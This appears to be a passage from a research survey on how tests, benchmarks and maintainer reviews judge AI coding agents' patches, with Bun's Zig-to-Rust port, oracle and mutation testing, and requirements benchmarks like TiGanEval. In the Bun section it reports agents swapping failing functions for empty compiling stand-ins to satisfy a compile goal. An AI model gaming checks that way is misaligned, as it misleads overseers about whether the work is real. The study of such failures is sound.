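On these assumptions, the official tests catch about three quarters of wrong patches in all three benchmarks. The share of wrong patches among the passing ones rises from 8% to 44% mostly because the tasks get harder. This is especially clear for the two SWE-bench sets, where the model was the same (GPT-5.6 Sol). DeepSWE uses tests written specifically to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. The calculation suggests that these tests catch mistakes about as well as the others do, and that DeepSWE's rate is high because there are many more mistakes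 to catch.

The estimates of *d* are probably somewhat high, because any wrong patch that the audit missed counts as correct. The audit also relies on a language model, GPT-5.5, to determine what each request requires.

The 7.6% figure for SWE-bench Verified is much lower than the 19.8% from SWE-ABS, but the two studies examined different agents and used different rules for rejecting a patch, so the difference does not measure how much models have improved. A better model would lower the figure even with the same tests, because *p* would fall.

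### What maintainers would accept

Passing a stricter test suite is still not the same as being good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that maintainers can merge into their project.) METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, used patches from five models:

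- Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the original version)
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- Claude 4 Opus
- Claude 4.5 Sonnet
- GPT-5

The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and said they would merge only 68% of them. METR used this figure as the baseline, so a model gets an adjusted score of 50% if the maintainers would merge 34% of its patches.

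Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores from the maintainers. METR also estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

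Not all the rejected patches were wrong. The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality. Poor quality includes wordy code and code that ignores the project's conventions, and GPT-5 had more trouble with quality than Anthropic's models did. Ordinary tests don't check for these flaws, which need not cause a failure in use. The study therefore shows that tests overstate how many patches a project could use unchanged, but it doesn't measure hidden bugs.

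The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise their patches after a reviewer comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old.

METR's results support one of the formula's assumptions. The maintainers reviewed a small number of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

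### Strong tests: the Bun port

The translation of Bun from Zig to Rust shows what agents can do with much better tests. Bun's developers had written its test suite in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, calls this a crucial factor in making the translation possible.

The suite was also very large. According to Sumner, it had 60,624 tests on one version of Linux, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. Because the tests existed before the port began, the agents could not build their own misunderstandings into them. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he made sure they were running before he merged the new code.

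The agents used the tests as a to-do list. When the full suite first ran on the project's test servers, 972 test files had failures. Two days later only 23 did, and eventually the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun tests.

The tests were only partly responsible for the success, because the agents had other checks too. They could compare every file with the original, and the Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors. At least two other agents also checked each change for bugs. These reviewers were necessary because, when Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, some agents replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the agents stopped using stand-ins within hours.

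By July 2026, about two months after the merge, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all of which the team has fixed. That is few for a change that added over a million lines, though there may be more that nobody has found. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. Anthropic moved Claude Code to the Rust version in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed.

Even so, all 19 regressions got past a suite with more than a million checks. Sumner describes several of them:

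- One line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. In Zig it always ran. The agent translated it into a Rust instruction that the compiler removes from release builds, the versions that users receive. The feature worked in debug builds, which developers use, and broke in release builds.
- The old code ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files. The new code crashed on them.
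- An agent used 64 as a temporary value for a size that should have been 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The last of these is a typical coverage gap, since no test used anywhere near that many file names. Bun's team has since set up continuous fuzzing, which runs the code that reads files on generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 more proposed fixes.

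## Can the assistant write the missing tests itself?

Bun's developers already had a huge test suite when agents began translating the program. Many projects don't, and an obvious remedy is to let the assistant write the tests. It can write many quickly, but each one needs an oracle, a way to tell whether the program's output is correct. Working out the correct output is often harder than choosing the input. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

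Take the agent that discounted single items over $40 instead of whole carts over $40. Suppose it then writes a test for its own code:

```python
def cart_total(prices):
    return sum(p * 0.9 if p > 40 else p for p in prices)

def test_two_items():
    assert cart_total([30, 30]) == 60
```

The input is well chosen, since the correct total is $54 and the function returns a different amount. But the agent took the expected value from the function, either by reading the code or by running it and copying the result, so the test passes. When someone later corrects the function, the test will fail and the fix will look like a mistake.

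An agent that writes the test without looking at the code can still make this error if it misreads the rule the same way both times. Voting among several generated solutions may not help either. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* that the solutions may all share one misconception. They recommend recording separately who chose a test's input, who decided the expected output and what confirmed it.

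### How often generated tests lock in an error

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured this on 145 past changes to three Python projects. They planted small errors in the changed code and kept only those that the project's own tests missed and some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. The researchers ran each test on both versions:

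| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks in the error (passes on faulty code, fails on correct code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the error (fails on faulty code, passes on correct code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

One planted error in SciPy reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call raised an exception. The generated test passed only if the call raised that exception.

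The procedure makes such results more likely, because the model revises each test until it passes on the code it was given. Existing test generators work the same way and would have discarded the few tests that revealed an error, because those tests failed. When the researchers followed the bad tests through later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% still protected their error at the end. The errors were artificial and the model was small, so the percentages may differ for real mistakes and stronger agents.

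### SWEPatchTest: can generated tests tell right patches from wrong ones?

An agent that is fixing a bug has a better guide than the faulty code, namely the description of the problem. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured how well agents turn such descriptions into tests:

1. The researchers started with 1,144 repair tasks from three benchmarks. They removed tasks whose official tests were weak or tied to one solution, and then tasks that a panel of test-writing agents found easy. This left 619 tasks in ten programming languages.
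2. They collected 82,579 patches for these tasks from 23 models, leaving out near-duplicates. The official tests sorted them into 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches.
3. Each agent read the description and the faulty project, and wrote a set of tests.
4. The researchers ran these tests on the faulty program, on the developers' fix and on every collected patch.

Good tests fail on the faulty program and pass on the developers' fix. Some earlier benchmarks check nothing more than this. SWEPatchTest also requires the tests to reject the wrong patches and accept the correct ones. The last column gives the share of tasks on which an agent's tests did all of this without a single error:

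| Model | Fail on the bug, pass on the fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No errors on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 49.6% | 84.7% | 61.7% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 82.5% | 49.4% | 4.5% |
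| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 80.5% | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.8% | 85.4% | 53.6% | 3.7% |

The last column is a very strict measure, because a task has 133 patches on average and one wrong verdict fails the whole task. The differences between the top three models are not statistically significant.

The middle columns are more useful in practice. All eight models' tests reject most wrong patches, but a high rejection rate isn't enough, because tests that fail on everything would reject 100% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests also reject half of the correct patches. If a team used them to filter 100 patches, half of them wrong, about 25 correct patches and at most 6 wrong ones would get through. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8, which reject 74.1% of wrong patches and accept 76.5% of correct ones, would let through about 38 correct patches and at most 13 wrong ones.

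Lu and colleagues describe two faults in the tests. Some check too little, so wrong patches pass. Others are tied to one solution and reject correct patches that work differently. For example, two correct patches for the database Redis fix how it formats certain numbers, but in different files. A test that checks the stored number accepts both patches, but a test that requires a call to a particular function would reject one of them.

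A single set of tests can both accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. The web server Caddy failed to start when a user listed several addresses under the `default_bind` setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the developers' fix. However, they didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so they accepted a wrong patch. They also required an error message when the setting was empty, so they rejected a correct patch. The problem description mentioned neither point.

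The Caddy case also shows a weakness of the benchmark, which counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests. The problem is probably greatest for DeepSWE, the source of 110 of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only 34.3% of the DeepSWE patches counted as correct, but the TestJack audit judged many of the DeepSWE patches that pass the official tests to be wrong. Some of the patches that Sol's tests seemed to reject by mistake may therefore have been wrong.

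Training can improve a model's ability to write tests. Lu and colleagues further trained a small open model on examples of test writing, chosen for how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. The share of tasks without errors rose from 1.3% to 3.9%. The model's success rate at repairing code on SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 67.5% to 71.8%.

### Do agents solve more tasks when they write tests?

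Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* that writing tests made little difference to how many tasks a model solved. They asked two models to write new test files and two others not to, and compared each with its usual behaviour on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 rarely writes test files by default. When asked to, it wrote them on almost every task and solved 359 tasks, the same total as before, gaining 27 and losing 27 others. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer. None of these differences is statistically significant, although the last two are large enough that a small benefit from testing remains possible.

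One likely reason is that many of these files aren't really tests. For all five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, the files contained more print commands than assertions, which compare a value with an expected one. Printing helps an agent see what the program does, but the agent still has to judge whether the result is right.

When agents do write assertions meant to stay in a project, the assertions are not obviously worse than people's. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which examined more than 200,000 test files, reports a similar split between strong and weak assertions in human and agent tests. However, the agents' tests were more likely to give different results from one run to the next.

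### Writing the test before the code

In test-driven development, the programmer writes a test from the requirement, runs it to confirm that it fails, and then writes code until it passes. The first run is important because a test that passes before the feature exists isn't testing the feature. An agent working in this order can't copy the expected value from its own code.

Hiding the code from the model seems to help. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026), five models wrote oracles for ten real bugs from descriptions of the correct behaviour, without seeing the program. The oracles matched the requirement more closely than they matched what the program did, though results varied widely and ten bugs is a small sample.

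*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, covering 2,051 requirements from eight projects. Agents could see each requirement and the names of the functions involved, but not the code that implemented it. OpenAI's Codex, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote tests that passed on the real program for 82.8% of the requirements. Only 33.8% of the requirements had tests that also caught every planted error the developers' own test caught. That share rises to 53.9% if the tests need to catch only 95% of those errors. GPT-6 Sol, a more expensive model, did no better.

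The quality of the tests limits what the agent can build from them. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises a patch until a given set of tests passes. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 94.3% of the tasks with the developers' tests and 68.0% with tests written by a model. On tasks where all the generated tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, the system solved 93.3%. The 94.3% figure overstates the system's performance, because the same tests both guided and graded it, and they accept some wrong patches. Still, the gap between 94.3% and 68.0% suggests that writing or checking the tests is a good use of a person's time.

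Telling an agent to work test-first is less reliable. *TDAD* (2026) found that such instructions increased the share of previously passing tests that a small model broke from 6.08% to 9.94%. Liang and colleagues report that the share fell to 1.82% when the agent also received a map of the existing tests its change might affect, but the agent didn't solve more tasks. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports better results for building web applications. A test-first process raised accuracy from 67.8% to 84.6% with an Anthropic Sonnet model, but brought no consistent gain with Qwen3.5, which misjudged test results and made needless repairs.

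### Recording what the old code does

A characterization test records a program's current behaviour. The developer or agent runs the old code on chosen inputs, saves the outputs, makes the change, and runs the new code on the same inputs. The test fails if any output differs. The expected values come from the old program, so nobody has to work them out.

Having the assistant write the missing tests is useful because models often break working code when they tidy it up. *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026) tested several models on 100 old PHP files. Before the models modernised the files, 83 were compatible with the new version of PHP. Afterwards, at most 59 were, whichever model did the work. Most of the damage was in files that didn't need to change.

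How much the tests catch then depends on the choice of inputs. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that needed repair after an upgrade of Python, Node.js or SQLite. They built the possible repairs from a fixed set of code fragments, so they could run every one. With typical inputs only, 41.0% of the wrong repairs passed. For each task, the researchers then used the release notes to add one input whose handling the upgrade affects, and took the expected output from the old program. With these inputs added, only 6.5% of the wrong repairs passed, and the tests rejected 1% of the correct ones.

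An assistant can choose these inputs too. GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost model that saw the release notes but not the repairs, chose up to three inputs per task, and 7.0% of the wrong repairs passed. This work suits an assistant well because it only has to find an input that exposes a wrong repair, and the old program provides the expected output.

The results were worse when models wrote whole programs. GPT-5.6 Luna made fewer mistakes than one small, weaker open model, but its mistakes were harder to catch. Among wrong programs that ran without errors on a typical input, the extra input reduced the share that passed from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 51.7% to 11.4% for the small model.

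*Managing the Stochastic* (2025) warns that a characterization test preserves old bugs. For the faulty discount code, such a test would record $60 as the expected result. It also can't show whether a change in output is wanted. After the Python upgrade, for example, the built-in `sum` function returns more accurate totals, which may no longer match those already stored in a company's accounts. Somebody who knows the business has to decide which totals to use.

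### Checking a rule on many inputs

A property-based test replaces the expected value with a rule that every result must obey. A library generates inputs, often hundreds of them, and looks for one that breaks the rule. In the discount example, the total should depend only on the sum of the prices, not on how the customer divides the order into items. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, the rule looks like this:

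```python
@given(lists(integers(1, 100)))
def test_only_the_sum_matters(prices):
    assert cart_total(prices) == cart_total([sum(prices)])
```

The agent's code breaks the rule on many inputs. It charges $60 for two $30 items but $54 for one $60 item. The test finds the error even though nobody has calculated a correct total.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent look for bugs in 100 Python packages this way. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed rules supported by what it read, wrote and ran the tests, and checked each failure before reporting it. One rule was that a function in NumPy, a widely used mathematics library, should never draw a negative number from a certain probability distribution. Rounding errors sometimes made it do so, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. The agent produced 984 reports. The researchers reviewed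 50 of them and judged 56% to be real bugs. Each real bug cost about $10 to find.

More recent work extends this to other kinds of software. For *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), Naziri, Qin and colleagues tested ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. On *PBT-Bench* (2026), a set of 100 problems with planted bugs, the best agent found 83% of the bugs. The effect of instructions to use property-based testing ranged across models from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 42.

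A rule can be wrong, just as an expected value can. Maaz and colleagues' agent assumed that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. The function sometimes returned other days, but the maintainers explained that this was intended because it also supports an older calendar. A correct rule may also be too weak. For example, code that took 20% off every cart over $40 would pass the test above. An agent that interprets the discount as applying to single items has no reason to propose that rule.

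### Planting errors to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how sensitive a set of tests is. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small error, and runs the tests on every copy. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) gives the usual terms. A faulty copy is a mutant. The tests kill it if they detect the difference, and otherwise it survives. The mutation score is:

killed mutants ÷ all mutants

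Here is the correct discount function, with a single test:

```python
def cart_total(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    return total * 0.9 if total > 40 else total

def test_two_items():
    assert cart_total([30, 30]) == 54
```

A tool might make these five mutants:

| Change | Result for two $30 items | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `> 40` becomes `< 40` | $60 | Killed |
| `0.9` becomes `0.8` | $48 | Killed |
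| `*` becomes `/` | $66.67 | Killed |
| `> 40` becomes `>= 40` | $54 | Survives |
| `> 40` becomes `> 50` | $54 | Survives |

The test runs every line but kills only three of the five mutants, a score of 60%. The two surviving mutants show which tests are missing. A test that expects a $40 cart to cost $40 would kill the fourth mutant, and one that expects a $45 cart to cost $40.50 would kill the fifth, raising the score to 100%.

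Mutation scores can be far below coverage. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found some sets of tests with 100% coverage and a mutation score of 4%. In Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment, SciPy's own tests killed 12,032 of 20,544 mutants, or 58.6%. Not every surviving mutant indicates a gap in the tests, because some don't change what the program does and no test can detect them. A model wrote tests that killed 3,483 of SciPy's 8,512 survivors.

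An assistant can write tests aimed at the surviving mutants, the deliberate faults that existing tests miss. Wang and colleagues' system passes these mutants back to the model and asks for tests that catch them, which gave higher scores than ordinary prompting. Meta uses a similar system on its own software. Engineers describe a concern in words, and a model plants realistic faults of that kind and writes tests to catch them (*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, 2025). SWE-ABS used the same idea to expose wrong patches that had passed the official tests.

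A serious limitation of the mutation score is that it is calculated as if the current program were correct. The agent that misread the discount could test its own version by expecting $60 for two $30 items, $45 for one $50 item and $40 for one $40 item. Those tests would get a perfect score by killing all five of the corresponding mutants in the wrong code. A high score is good evidence only if the expected values come from a source other than the program.

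### Requirements that nobody has written down

None of these techniques would have supplied the requirement missing from the payment retry. The old checkout never retried a payment, so there is no earlier retry behaviour to record. A rule that each order is charged at most once would expose the error if the fake payment service behaved like the live one, but somebody has to think of both the rule and the need for a realistic fake. Mutation testing changes existing code, so its score would not reveal that the user and the agent had misunderstood what a timeout means.

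Qi and colleagues found the same limit in their experiment. Of the tests that passed but missed errors the developers' tests caught, between 90% and 99% fell short where the requirement was vague about the starting conditions or didn't state the expected result.

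## What does the assistant miss when a request leaves requirements out?

Sometimes the user knows a requirement but doesn't state it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that interpreted a request for pagination as infinite scrolling, when the developer wanted page-by-page navigation. In other cases, such as the payment retry, the user doesn't know the requirement exists.

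An agent has to fill these gaps from different sources. Only the user can settle a preference, unless the project contains a precedent, such as other lists with numbered pages. When the user doesn't know the answer, the agent has to find it in the code and records, or by running the program.

### How often real requests are incomplete

Liu and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. In 56 of them, the opening request left out something that later proved necessary. Users added useful requirements during those sessions, and annotators judged that an agent could have worked out 52% of these requirements before the user stated them.

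That 52% probably overestimates what an agent could learn from the project at the start. The annotators counted everything that had happened in the session up to that point, including error messages and the results of earlier attempts. They also knew what the user went on to ask for, which makes a requirement look easier to predict. Even so, they judged that the other 48% had to come from the user.

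Incomplete requests don't usually ruin a session. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Much of that success depended on users, who corrected, rejected or reported a fault in the agent's output after about 46% of prompts. These developers had chosen to publish their sessions, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent in detail. Less attentive users would probably leave more of the agent's wrong guesses uncorrected.

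Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, and used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of these episodes. In 44% of the misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes, the request had left out something important. Agents broke an explicit instruction more often, in 38% of episodes. These counts leave out wrong guesses that the developer didn't notice, which are the most likely to reach production.

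### Six kinds of missing requirement

For *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) asked ten experienced engineers at large technology companies what they need to know before coding and which omissions most often lead to wrong code. They derived six kinds of implicit requirement from the answers and used these to build a benchmark, released in August 2026.

SWE-RPG has 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects: 113 bug fixes and 50 new features. Each task pairs a real request with the change that the project's developers eventually accepted. GPT-5.4 compared the request with the project, the accepted change and its tests, and listed the important points that the request had left open. A further automated step checked each point against the evidence, and two of the researchers reviewed every one. On average a task has 4.5 implicit requirements. The questions in this table are invented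 illustrations for an online shop that wants a discount:

| Kind of requirement | Illustration | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | Should orders placed by phone get the discount too? | 1.21 |
| Interfaces and protocols | What should the function return for an invalid discount code? | 0.99 |
| Technical context | Which version of Python does the shop run? | 0.72 |
| Business semantics | Does the order total include delivery? | 0.60 |
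| Meaning of the data | Is an item with an empty price free, or is its price unknown? | 0.54 |
| Code structure and naming | Which module should contain the new rule? | 0.47 |

In one real task, a user of OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data, reported that importing a TSV file, in which tabs separate the columns, removed spaces at the beginning and end of values even with trimming switched off. OpenRefine uses the same importer for CSV files, which usually have commas between the columns. The request didn't mention CSV, but CSV imports had to keep working as before. The developers' fix changes two settings in the part of the importer that reads TSV files.

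An agent could easily solve the reported problem by changing how the importer treats spaces in every file type. A test that imports only a TSV file would pass, but CSV files would import differently than before. The missing requirement is a limit on the change, so an agent can violate it by changing too much.

### Where failed runs go wrong

Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six models each, and ran every combination twice on every task. The agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. The best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, solved 49.7%, and the worst, Codex with MiniMax-M3, solved 17.8%.

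For each failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol received the task, the reference lists of requirements and planning steps, and a shortened record of what the agent had done. It then named the earliest stage at which the run had gone wrong. The researchers checked 50 of these labels, and 46 matched the one that people had agreed on. The results cover all runs, including successful ones, and vary with the combination of agent and model:

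| Earliest stage that went wrong | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Understanding the requirements | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| Planning the change | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| Writing the code | 7.4% to 37.4% |

On average, 46.7% of runs failed at the requirements or planning stage, which is about two thirds of all failures. Requirements were the largest category of failure for most combinations.

The program around the model affects how often runs fail on requirements rather than on code. Codex and Claude Code solved almost the same share of tasks when both used DeepSeek V4 Pro (40.5% and 39.3%). Codex failed on requirements in 26.4% of runs and on code in 23.9%, while Claude Code failed on requirements in 40.5% and on code in 7.4%.

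Labelling each failed run by its earliest error favours requirements as the explanation. If an agent misunderstands the request and also writes faulty code, the run counts only as a requirements failure. The figures therefore don't show how many runs would have succeeded if the agent had been given the missing information.

### Which kinds agents miss most

GPT-5.6 Sol also checked whether each run's record showed that the agent had considered each implicit requirement. People reviewed a sample of 50 of these judgments and agreed with 96%. All three agents were best at recognising the intent and scope of a request, and weaker on interfaces, code structure and the meaning of the data. Codex covered 42.0% of the requirements about code structure and 41.9% of those about data. Claude Code's weakest category was code structure, at 54.2%.

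The agents' plans had a similar weakness, in that they most often left out constraints and validation. Claude Code's runs covered 79.7% of the reference points about where to make a change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. The other two agents covered less of each type, and their coverage fell in the same order.

These percentages measure what the agents' records show, which can differ from what the agents got right. An agent can follow a convention by copying nearby code without ever mentioning it. OpenCode had the lowest coverage on all three planning measures (24.8% on constraints and validation), yet it solved slightly more tasks than the other two agents. The ranking of categories is more informative than the exact percentages.

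Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) contains 100 tasks from 12 real projects. It checks whether the code works, how good its quality is, and whether it follows conventions that the instructions leave out. The top model on the Snorkel AI leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 57.9% of the tasks when the code only had to work and 34.7% when it also had to meet the other standards. About 40% of its working solutions therefore fell short in some way that a maintainer might object to. The stricter score combines several measures of quality, so unstated conventions account for only part of the gap.

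### TiGanEval: requirements that the user doesn't know

TiGanEval (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests more directly whether agents can find requirements for themselves. The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as machine-learning experiments. Each task has five requirements, and an agent can discover all of them from the code, the records or experiments before it submits anything. The opening request covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

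The researchers ran each task under three conditions:

- **Full:** the request states all five requirements.
- **Partial:** the request reflects the user's limited and sometimes mistaken understanding. The agent's standing instructions tell it to treat the user's messages as evidence, inspect the project and run experiments. The full condition uses the same instructions.
- **Literal:** the agent receives the same request as in the partial condition, but its standing instructions tell it to treat the request as complete and infer nothing beyond it.

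In the partial and literal conditions an agent can submit its work up to four times. Programs, not a language model, check each submission, and a run succeeds only if all five requirements pass. These are the success rates for the eight leading models:

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, after four | Full, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
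| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

On the first submission, every model's success rate was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial request than with the full one. The results with the full request show that the models could do most of this work when told what to do. Liu and colleagues did not test Anthropic's models or OpenAI's newer GPT-6 series.

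The drop is smaller when measured by individual requirements. MiMo-v2.6-Pro met 94.1% of them in the full condition and 69.4% in the partial one. If the five requirements were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be 0.941⁵, or 74%, in the full condition and 0.694⁵, or 16%, in the partial one. A 25-point drop on individual requirements would therefore be enough to lower the success rate by more than 50 points.

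The models also inferred many requirements that the requests left out. The opening requests cover about 14% of the requirements on average, but the eight models met between 42% and 69% of them on the first partial submission. That was 16 to 34 points more than in the literal condition, so what an agent is told about the status of a request greatly affects how many requirements it meets. It's unclear how much users would gain by adding such an instruction to an ordinary agent, because the literal instructions forbid inference and few real products do that.

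Users can't state requirements they don't know about, and stating many at once can make the results worse. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), which tested 60 requirements across three tasks, found that stating all of them in one prompt reduced performance. In TiGanEval, where each task has only five requirements, stating them all helped. *What Prompts Don't Say* also found that models often guessed unstated requirements correctly, but inconsistently, and that this behaviour was more likely to get worse after a model update than behaviour specified in the prompt. A user may therefore come to rely on a correct guess that the next version of the model no longer makes.

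### One task in detail

In one TiGanEval task, the user wants a program that checks every night whether a company's services still have their approved settings. The user explains that an older script raised false alarms when the servers reported their settings in a different order, and asks for a list of problems for the morning operator and a compliance figure for a weekly meeting.

The request leaves out four of the five requirements. For example, a problem that lasts several nights should keep one entry in the log, with a fixed identifier and the date it first appeared. This rule isn't written anywhere in the project, but the agent can replay recorded runs and see it in the printed identifiers and dates. Other recordings show what should happen when a problem disappears and returns, or when somebody deletes a set of approved settings.

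Kimi K3 met three of the five requirements on its first submission, including two it worked out from the records. GPT-5.6 Luna met only the stated one at first, then corrected its work after each complaint and met all five on the fourth attempt. In the literal condition, Luna met none on any attempt. It failed even the stated requirement because it stored settings as they arrived instead of converting them to a standard form in the exact way the project's code defines.

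GPT-5.6 Sol met two requirements on its first attempt and never improved. Its first repair removed the duplicate log entries the user had reported, but another symptom of the same problem appeared at the next review. Sol then submitted unchanged work twice.

### Feedback and planning

After a failed submission, a simulated user describes one visible consequence of the most important unmet requirement. GPT-5.6 Terra writes the user's messages from a prepared observation, without seeing the agent's score or the list of requirements.

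Every leading model improved over four submissions, but none reached the success rate it had when given the full request. Most of the progress came from problems that the user had reported. The models fixed 45% of these by the next submission and another 15% by the one after that. They had not fixed the remaining 40% by then, although in 84% of those cases the same model met the requirement when the full request stated it.

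The main difficulty is that a complaint describes only one case of a more general requirement. In one task, a program reads responses that arrive in pieces over a network. The user reports that the program finished reading a response but didn't release the connection. The program must also release the connection if the response fails or if the program stops reading halfway, and it must never read from the connection after releasing it. An agent can fix and test the reported case and still leave the other two cases broken.

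Feedback worked much better on software tasks than on research tasks. On the software tasks, Kimi K3, MiMo-v2.6-Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached success rates of 82.5% to 85.0% after four submissions, 7.5 to 12.5 points below their results with a full request. On the research tasks, no model got above 29.2%. Liu and colleagues explain that a missed software requirement often produces a visible fault when the agent runs the program. A missed research requirement, such as a proper control in an experiment, causes no error, so the agent has to notice it by reading.

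The good software results also have a drawback that the benchmark doesn't measure. Outside a simulation, each complaint would mean that somebody had already run into the problem.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether planning could replace feedback. In their plan mode, the agent can only read files, run experiments and ask questions until it has written a complete plan. It then gets its editing tools back, carries out the plan and submits once. They compared this with the first submission in the partial condition:

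| Model | Requirements met, without → with plan mode | Success, without → with plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.6% → 45.9% | 3.1% → 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% → 55.3% | 21.9% → 17.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.3% → 55.0% | 25.0% → 21.9% |

Plan mode didn't raise any model's success rate. Luna's small gain in requirements met is probably noise, since Luna averaged 44.7% over three repeated runs without plan mode. DeepSeek's loss is much larger than its normal variation. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then followed a plan that covered only part of the task. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a knowledgeable person reviews the plan before the agent edits anything.

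### Why agents failed when the evidence was available

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs from the partial condition and identified the main cause of each failure. The runs came from all 12 models in the study, including four small open models that are not in the results above.

| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25 |
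| The agent's own test run showed the problem, but it made no correction | 21 |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the underlying rule | 11 |
| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the question | 5 |
| A repair broke a requirement that had previously passed | 4 |
| The agent got stuck, for example by repeating the same action or running out of room for text | 24 |

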